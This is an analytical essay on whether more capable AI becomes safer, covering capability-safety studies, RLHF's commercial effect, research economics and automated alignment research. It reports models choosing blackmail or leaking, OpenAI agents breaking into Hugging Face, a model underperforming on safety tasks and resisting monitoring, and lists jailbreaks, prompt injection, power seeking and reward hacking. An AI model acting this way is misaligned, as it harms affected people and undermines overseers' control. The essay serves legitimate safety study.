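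The differences between developers were clearer. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Models with similar capability scores could differ widely in safety depending on which company built them, which is hard to explain if capability is the main influence on safety.

Other studies found almost no relation between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' readiness to take dangerous actions with their user ratings on a public chatbot comparison site, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12 frontier models ran competing vending businesses in a simulation and could message each other. The more profitable models misbehaved in their messages about as often as the others, with a correlation of −0.07.

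The evidence is also mixed on whether bigger models are easier to corrupt. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reported that this effect grew with size across 13 models, with a correlation of 0.67. That correlation came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation with size among eight models. Several of those eight have between 4 and 31 billion parameters, so the two results could both be right if the problem gets worse only in very large models.

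Capability can also change how a model fails. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times and split the models' errors into bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance, which comes from inconsistent answers. Total error is squared bias plus variance, and they call variance's share of the total error-incoherence.

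In an invented example, a small model has a total error of 0.40 and a larger one has 0.20, and variance accounts for 0.10 of the error in each. The larger model is better, but half of its error is unpredictable, compared with a quarter of the small model's. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Longer reasoning also went with less consistent errors across the tasks they measured.

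Hägele and colleagues expect such systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would reassure people who fear a determined, hostile AI, but it is less favorable to Huang's argument. The researchers doubt that scale alone will remove the inconsistency, and people will give more capable systems harder and longer tasks.

Together, the studies give Huang good reason to expect more accurate and competent systems, but much less reason to expect honest or restrained ones, because the correlations between capability and such behaviour range from modestly positive to strongly negative.

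### What the incidents of 2026 can show

Most of these studies used models well below the 2026 frontier. The evidence from frontier models consists of a few cases. OpenAI concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI has also said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. In the system card (its report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for the newer Opus 5.5.

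These cases refute the claim that every more capable model is safer than the one before. They can't show how often greater capability makes models less safe, or that capability caused the problems. Companies search most thoroughly for problems in their strongest models, and the news doesn't cover months without incidents. A developer may also raise a risk rating because its tests have improved or because people now use the model for more serious work.

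The Hugging Face incident is hard to trace to a single cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Part of the failure was therefore human, and a more capable model would not have corrected that part.

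OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The troubling behaviour had begun about two months earlier. METR has since called for deeper investigations into, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If they had, the lesson would be about how developers train capable models, and a slower developer could make the same mistake.

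### Did training on human feedback speed up commercial AI?

The best-known dispute about whether safety work speeds up capability concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. RLHF uses a second model that scores answers by how much people like them. A standard version assumes that if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula doesn't distinguish an answer people like because it is harmless from one they like because it is clever. Training on such scores can therefore make a model both better behaved and more useful, which helps explain why results on MT-Bench, a test built to match human preferences, correlated so closely with capability.

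Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people judging what an AI system does, so researchers had good reason to get a basic version working before they took on harder problems. He did not defend all RLHF research, however. He wanted alignment research to address real alignment problems, and he rejected any loose assumption that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

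He also thought the commercial effect was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and developers had other rough ways to fix the obvious problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, which the commenter thought was mostly due to RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capability as much as roughly $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

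The $10 billion figure is a guess, and human feedback was not the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model. But the commenter's point about the race does not depend on the exact figure. A method that adds little to a model's abilities can still have a large effect if it turns a research system into something millions of people want to use.

How much safety researchers are to blame for this depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can test. Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have moved to language models anyway and used RLHF or something equally good. If a similar product would have appeared six months later without the early work, then that work brought the race forward by six months, however large the race became.

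### The argument over small accelerations

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejected the defence that someone else would soon have done the same work. They argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people are competing, and that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT. They also pointed out that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused one this way.

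They also argued that a small push early on has large effects later because progress can grow exponentially. Critics in the discussion replied that this confuses the amount of capability with the date it arrives. Suppose capability doubles every *T* years and a discovery multiplies it once by *m*. Every later milestone then arrives *T* × log₂(*m*) years earlier, whether the discovery came early or late. That time difference stays the same even as the gap in capability grows. If capability doubles each year, a one-off gain of 10% brings the danger forward by about 50 days.

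Early accelerations would shorten the remaining time by more if progress grew faster than exponentially, which one participant thought possible. So the reply refutes Conjecture's argument as stated, but it doesn't show that early accelerations are harmless. Losing fifty days might matter a great deal if they were lost from the last months before a dangerous system is built.

Conjecture also wanted people to scrutinise arguments for advancing capability more strictly than arguments for caution, because anyone who finds a reason to advance it gains money and prestige. That's a sensible precaution, but a researcher can't use it to estimate how much harm a given project does.

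Christiano agreed that, other things being equal, safety researchers should choose topics that speed up capability as little as possible. But he estimated that the harm from speeding it up was only about 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. He argued that this estimate was probably too high, because it counted safety research as 10% of everything that makes AI safer but treated capability research as the only thing bringing advanced AI closer. He thought capability research accounted for less than 30% of the progress toward advanced AI, with the rest coming from sources such as better chips and experience with products. His own estimate of the harm was nearer 1%. He also thought that faster progress now would slow some progress later, which would reduce the harm further.

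Avoiding every safety project that might also speed up capability would hinder safety research. Christiano guessed that ruling out 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

Christiano's ratio is an average built from guesses, and an average is a poor guide to an unusual project. If side effects normally offset 1% of a project's benefit, they would have to be 100 times the usual size to cancel it entirely. If they normally offset 10%, ten times the usual size would be enough. Someone could therefore accept both Christiano's average and the commenter's account of ChatGPT by thinking that RLHF was an exception.

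### A rule for choosing safety work

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give more weight to side effects on capability. In their checklist, they ask researchers whether a project improves general abilities such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions, and whether it advances safety only along with, or as a result of, other capabilities. A yes to either question counts against the project but isn't decisive, because they aim to improve the balance between safety and capability.

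A project that brings adequate safety knowledge forward by *s* months and a dangerous capability forward by *c* months narrows the safety gap only if *s* is larger than *c*. If *s* is six and *c* is one, the gap narrows by five months. Christiano expects *c* to be tiny for most safety work, so he would rarely turn down a good project because of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to check *c* for each project, because a project can look like safety work and still have a large *c*.

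RLHF does badly on their checklist because the list includes helpfulness and following instructions. Training aimed at a specific safety problem tends to do better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning made agents much less vulnerable, and by more than general gains in capability would explain. The honesty interventions in the MASK study should also do well on the checklist, because they target lying, which more computing power had not reduced.

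The checklist's two co-authors later worked on *Safetywashing*, which recommends that creators of safety benchmarks report how strongly the scores correlate with capability. That would make it harder to present a larger model as a safety advance. It would not settle the dispute over RLHF, because the correlation doesn't measure how much investment a popular product attracts.

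## Why can capability research not simply stand in for safety research?

Some capability research also makes AI safer. If it did so reliably enough, developers could put all their effort into capability and AI would still become safer. Whether that could work depends on how the two kinds of research combine.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Gas and electricity are substitutes for heating a house. Ovens and bakers are complements in a bakery, so an owner who doubles the ovens without hiring anyone won't sell much more bread.

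### How far can better models replace safety labour?

Economists often put a number on this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to safety research, the function is

*S* = [*wK*^*r* + (1 − *w*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

*S* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month. *K* is the capability input, the quality of the models and tools that capability research has given them. *L* is safety labour, the time people spend on safety research. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Better models make an extra hour of safety labour more valuable at any finite σ, so economists use 1 as the threshold, calling the inputs complements below it and substitutes above it. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*^*w* × *L*^(1 − *w*).

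The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let *w* be 0.5, and let *K* and *L* both start at 1, so that *S* is also 1. Capability input then doubles while safety labour stays fixed. If σ is 0.1, *r* is −9 and *K*^*r* falls from 1 to about 0.002. The sum in brackets falls to 0.501, and *S* becomes 0.501^(−1/9), or 1.08, so researchers learn only 8% more per month from models that are twice as good. If σ is 2, *r* is 0.5, the sum rises to 1.207, and *S* becomes 1.207², or 1.46, so researchers learn 46% more from the same improvement.

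| Elasticity σ | *S* if capability input doubles | *S* if it grows tenfold | Highest possible *S* with fixed labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the fixed staff set a limit that no improvement in models can raise. There is no such limit when σ is 1 or more, and a tenfold improvement in models then makes a large difference.

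Complementarity does not count against capability research when capability input is scarce. Suppose there are four units of safety labour for each unit of capability input. Doubling the capability input then doubles safety knowledge, from 1.08 to 2.16, even with σ at 0.1. Alignment researchers were arguably in that position before large language models existed, with plenty of questions and almost nothing to test them on. Amodei's remark about a gold mine suggests that there is now more to study than researchers have the people and time for.

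The closest estimates of σ concern capability research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well researchers' labour can replace the computing power that a company uses for experiments. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could afford, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the frontier had become more expensive.

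Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing because they lacked better data. Their result is a reason for caution in guessing σ for safety research, since the same data gave opposite answers depending on what counted as the input. The case for weak substitution therefore rests mostly on arguments about what safety research is like.

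### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares (2022), in *a note about differential technological development*, distinguished parallel research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

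If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but a project that brings it forward by two years leaves too little, even if that project also completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares used this example to reject a defence he occasionally met, that a project is good overall because it advances alignment more than capability. If the serial work finishes last, speeding up only the parallel work doesn't produce adequate safety knowledge any sooner.

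He gives observing how an AI system behaves as an example of parallel work, since many people could do it together. His example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares this to developing general relativity, which he thinks needed somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, trained in a half-right framework but young enough to replace it.

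The underlying limit is Amdahl's law, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a hard upper bound on how much parallel work can speed up a job. If a share *q* of the job is serial and *n* times as many workers do the rest, the job goes 1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*) times as fast. If a tenth of the work is serial, a hundred times as many workers make the job go about nine times as fast, and no number of workers can make it go more than ten times as fast.

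People who replied to Soares questioned how much of alignment is serial. One pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, while many people can work on engineering in parallel, as they did in wartime technology programmes. The answer was that nobody yet knew, even in principle, what aligning an AGI would involve, so there was no well-specified engineering problem to give a large staff. Another commenter proposed "alignment escape velocity", in which people never find a complete theory but always know enough to align the next system, and use each aligned system to help align the one after. That would replace one 25-year chain of work with many short ones, as long as nobody built a system that people didn't yet know how to align.

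Serial work can also depend on better models. A third commenter noted that researchers can mostly interpret what the parts of a large image-recognition network respond to, but can't do this for very small networks trained on handwritten digits. If interpretability advances through a sequence of insights, some of them may have to wait for a richer system. Faster thinking can also shorten serial work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that adding AI agents does not speed up the serial part of research, but that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of it in a few days.

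Capability research has serial parts too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that hires an enormous number of engineers but won't have doubled its productivity ten minutes later, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. In AI research, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need a way to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell adds that AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, and that tools for dividing up work can improve.

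So Soares's argument requires safety research to have a longer chain of steps that must be done in order. One commenter asked him whether building an AGI also takes many serial years, and guessed that he thought it took few or none. If capability research needed as much serial time as safety research, adding researchers would not shorten either chain much, and his conclusion would be much weaker. If Belrose is right that little came of the work at MIRI, where Soares worked, its history also suggests that serial time alone is not enough.

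### Failures that are hard to score

Capability researchers can usually find out quickly whether an idea worked. They train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment researchers lack an equivalent signal. They want to know whether a model will act against its developers' intentions once people rely on it, but they can't safely test this by putting a very capable model where it could do serious harm. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about how a very capable model would behave in real use.

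Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, call such judgements "fuzzy" because experts may disagree about the answer and no test settles it. The hardest are those that people get systematically wrong. Physicists made this kind of mistake in the nineteenth century, when they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them, and the delay did little harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only when the AI causes a catastrophe.

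Adding more tests helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five tests rely on the same mistaken assumption, so they all miss the same models, the chance is still 1 in 10. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers will mistake correlated results for independent ones, because their studies share methods, assumptions and often the same AI assistants.

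The best evidence on the other side comes from failures that researchers have learned to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten of them, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They let AI agents propose training methods to fix each failure, see the scores and try again. They scored most attempts on three to five benchmarks at once. The best methods improved the scores on all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

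Safety research can therefore get quick feedback once somebody has turned a failure into a test, which is all that Chen and colleagues claim. They chose failures that public benchmarks already covered, and found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. Turning a hidden failure into a test is slower. OpenAI's researchers had to notice that Astra was doing poor work on safety tasks before they could build the evaluation that measured the problem. Faster capability research produces more models to run through existing tests, but it doesn't show which tests are missing.

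### Competition for chips and people

The production function holds safety labour fixed while capability input grows. In practice, expanding one kind of research can shrink the other, because both use the same computing power and many of the same skills. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, so giving more chips to one use leaves fewer for the others.

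Companies under commercial pressure tend to prioritise capability research over safety research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of very powerful AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports they cite, broke the promise. They expect fierce competition to draw human and AI labour towards capability research too.

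One reply is that the total supply of computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so 5% of next year's supply equals 20% of this year's. Capable products help pay for the chips. But a constant share supports more safety experiments only if those experiments don't need more computing power as models grow, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that experiments near the frontier do. Rapid progress may also attract people to safety research. Soares imagines a capability researcher who says that the best minds will turn to alignment once they face a misaligned system. He grants this for the sake of argument, but answers that the newcomers would add many researcher-years with few calendar years left, so they couldn't do the work that has to happen in sequence.

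Competition for chips is also less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a company can change how it divides them. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of chips given to safety research. A company that raises that share from 5% to 10% then learns about 21% faster. Taking those chips from capability research, which had 50%, slows that research by only about 5% for models of a given strength. Because of the square root, even giving all the chips to safety research would make learning only 2.7 times as fast as at 5%. These assumptions have not been measured, but if they are roughly right, the first chips a company moves to safety research do the most good.

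### Laws and institutions keep their own pace

Some of the work of making AI safe happens outside laboratories. Governments have to keep powerful systems away from people who would misuse them, and rival states have to agree not to attack each other over who gets AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that progress in machine learning alone cannot solve such problems, and that there is a limit to how fast many of the processes involved can go. Legislators need time to deliberate, particularly in democracies, and cultures and institutions need time to adjust. Racing also encourages secrecy, which leaves the public with less information to deliberate on.

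They concede that AI can help here, citing evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. An agreement without penalties leaves out much of what takes legislators so long, such as deciding who checks compliance and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. AI might help draft those rules, but people with opposed interests would still have to accept them.

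### Less time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine several of these points in what they call the safety research dependence argument. Their target is the view that a country should race to build AGI before its competitors. Supporters of racing often say that progress in alignment depends on progress at the frontier, so slowing down would gain little. The two philosophers' reply goes in four steps:

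1. Suppose racing makes AI development twice as fast at every point.
2. Each generation of AI then lasts half as long before a more capable one replaces it.
3. Researchers therefore make less safety progress with each generation, other things being equal.
4. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, they have made less safety progress in total.

If danger rises with capability, faster development is less safe. On this argument, researchers need capable models, but they also need time to work with them.

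The argument's third step doesn't depend on a month of safety research always yielding the same amount of knowledge. Assuming that would beg the question against people who think capable models make the research more productive. In the earlier invented example, researchers learned five times as much in a late year as in an early one, and going twice as fast still halved what they knew when danger arrived.

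In that example, the fast developer reaches the dangerous level at year 5 with 9 units of safety knowledge, while the slow one reaches it later with 18. Comparing them at year 5 obscures this difference, because the slow developer has only 5 units by then, so speed seems to have nearly doubled safety knowledge.

This holds for any set of yields. Gan writes the monthly yield of safety research as a function of capability. Total knowledge at a given level is then the sum, over all earlier levels, of the yield times the time spent there. Doubling the speed halves every term in the sum. The argument therefore holds even if output per month changes as models improve, as long as researchers with the same models don't learn more per month just because development is going faster.

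If a race brought more people into safety research, they might make up for having half the time, but they would have to learn twice as much per month from the same models. In the production function with equal weights and σ at 2, that takes about 3.3 times as much safety labour. With σ at 0.5 or below, no amount of labour is enough, because the models available at each level limit how much researchers can learn. Making up the lost time is harder still if the race diverts people and chips to capability research. It is also harder if computing power keeps growing at its own pace, because a faster developer then reaches each level with fewer chips.

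A better objection is that researchers may run out of things to learn. If they learn everything they can from a generation of models in six months, replacing it then instead of after a year loses no knowledge. If they are still learning after six months but with diminishing returns, doubling the speed loses less than half of what they would have learned in the year. How quickly researchers run out of things to learn from a model is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a test that takes an afternoon and a theory that takes years.

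Early lessons can also go out of date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers when to start a single 12-month pause for safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. If lessons stay useful, the best time is the beginning, whether the research yield stays constant or triples over the period. If instead the yield is constant but half of what researchers know loses its value over the period, the best start moves to about month 2. If both changes happen, it moves to about month 9. These results, which are again illustrative, suggest that rising productivity and fading knowledge together are a reason to spend the extra time later, with stronger models, which is compatible with slowing down.

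None of this proves that a slower developer faces less total danger. More knowledge makes each month safer, but slower development adds months in which existing systems can go wrong. Gan points out that delay would increase the total danger if all of it came at a constant rate from systems already in use and the move to stronger ones added none.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make another argument that doesn't depend on how much research produces. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's capability stays below the level it knows how to handle. Much safety research measures how close a developer is to that limit. A warning that the next AI model would cross it is useful only if the developer can hold that model back, and a race makes that harder. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra indicates that a company with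 strong rivals can still act on a warning, though it might not if a rival were about to release something better.

### Speeding up only the protective part

If capability research cannot stand in for safety research, the obvious policy is differential development, which here means speeding up safety research but not capability research. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the 2022 *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced a paper that would introduce the idea to more researchers and policymakers and examine where it could work. They had biotechnology in mind as well as AI.

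Under one rule that Gan studies, a regulator requires an AI company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. The company takes this from the computing power that serves customers and leaves capability research unchanged. By Gan's formula, raising the share from 5% to 25% would make safety learning about 1.6 times as fast without delaying any new model, but customers would get less service.

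The main objection to this rule is that a regulator would struggle to tell which computing is for safety. In the replies to Soares, one commenter observed that methods for supervising AI systems, when they work well, often make the systems more capable. For instance, a model that learns to find flaws in another model's answers can use the same skill to improve its own. Another commenter thought that research on how AI systems pursue goals was very dangerous, because it brings AGI closer, but also necessary for aligning any AGI. Companies would have a strong incentive to classify such work as safety research, and researchers who enjoy it can usually think of a way it might help.

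Safety and capability research do not overlap completely. A commenter in the same discussion argued that AGI is brought closer mainly by scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power, and that interpretability research makes little difference to when it arrives. If that is right, a government could restrict the largest training runs and leave researchers free to study existing models, without having to classify every project as safety or capability research. The rule would still miss capability gains from better methods rather than more chips, and some of those gains would come from the work on supervision that safety researchers most want to do.

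## Can more capable AI do the safety research itself?

A good enough model could become one of the researchers working on safety, though it couldn't fully replace the people who do this work. The strongest current argument for speed relies on automated safety research, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. The argument depends on three claims. First, capable AI can supply the labour that safety research is short of. Second, it can do the research fast, because AI systems work quickly and developers can run many copies of them. Third, this research keeps ahead of the systems it has to make safe, so each generation of AI helps people prepare for the next. If all three claims are true, the quickest way to get the safety work done is to build the AI that will do it.

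The first two claims don't imply the third, because the same AI can also do capability research. Whether safety stays ahead depends on which kind of research gains more from the AI's labour.

### From Superalignment to Carlsmith's essays

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimum viable product", an AI that is good enough at alignment research to help with the rest and safe enough to use for it. In July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team, which set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

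The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in two essays in 2025. The first argues for using AI labour to improve humanity's capacity to handle alignment, which he calls "AI for AI safety". The second, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up further capability research. In the other, safe access to more capable AI improves people's ability to handle later systems. He is most scared of scenarios in which the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour.

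Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human experts. People could try to build it unaided, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of a top expert. Building the research AI is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the research AI and then have its help. People might also be able to build the research AI even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith concludes that the second route is the better one to focus on.

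That is a good argument for automating safety research, but not for getting to capable AI sooner. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants automation largely because capability research may speed up anyway. He thinks holding back capability remains extremely important, and he later wrote a separate essay on the subject.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, researchers could test whether AI systems were able to do some of this work. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the company's agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it.

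The August study by Chen and colleagues went further, with ten separate failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
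| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

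Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read about one another's attempts before trying again. They could not use test data or copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude enforced these rules by reading their code before it ran.

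The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method closed. If the model starts at *b* on a benchmark whose maximum is 1 and ends at *x*, the method has closed (*x* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the distance. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of it. Chen and colleagues combined the scores on the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the distance on one benchmark and 10% on the other gets 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks gets zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

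According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of work in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

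Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. The geometric mean also penalized people who had only one try, since neglecting one benchmark could reduce the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

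The agents' lead also looks smaller when one compares best results instead of averages. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the distance across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer than the average suggests.

Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so people seem to add little to the search. However, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used a single known technique, and most of their methods overall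 refined published ones, which would not exist for a failure nobody has studied.

### The same model on open questions

Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and a separate budget for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

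Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had tried, but they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

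One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed. That mistake could be dangerous in safety research, where an AI might look for a few kinds of deception, find none, and report that a model is honest.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Encouragingly, they saw no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. The agent working on personas also produced a minor finding about how narrow training spreads bad behaviour, which interested the original authors. Developers have since released stronger models,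 so these results may understate what agents can do now.

Chen and Kirgis used the same model, which suggests that the type of task explains much of the difference in their results. Chen and colleagues leave part of the work to people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), which studied AI agents that create benchmarks, found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

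### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

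eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that that figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI made these measurements itself and expects research as a whole to speed up less than the figures for individual tasks suggest.

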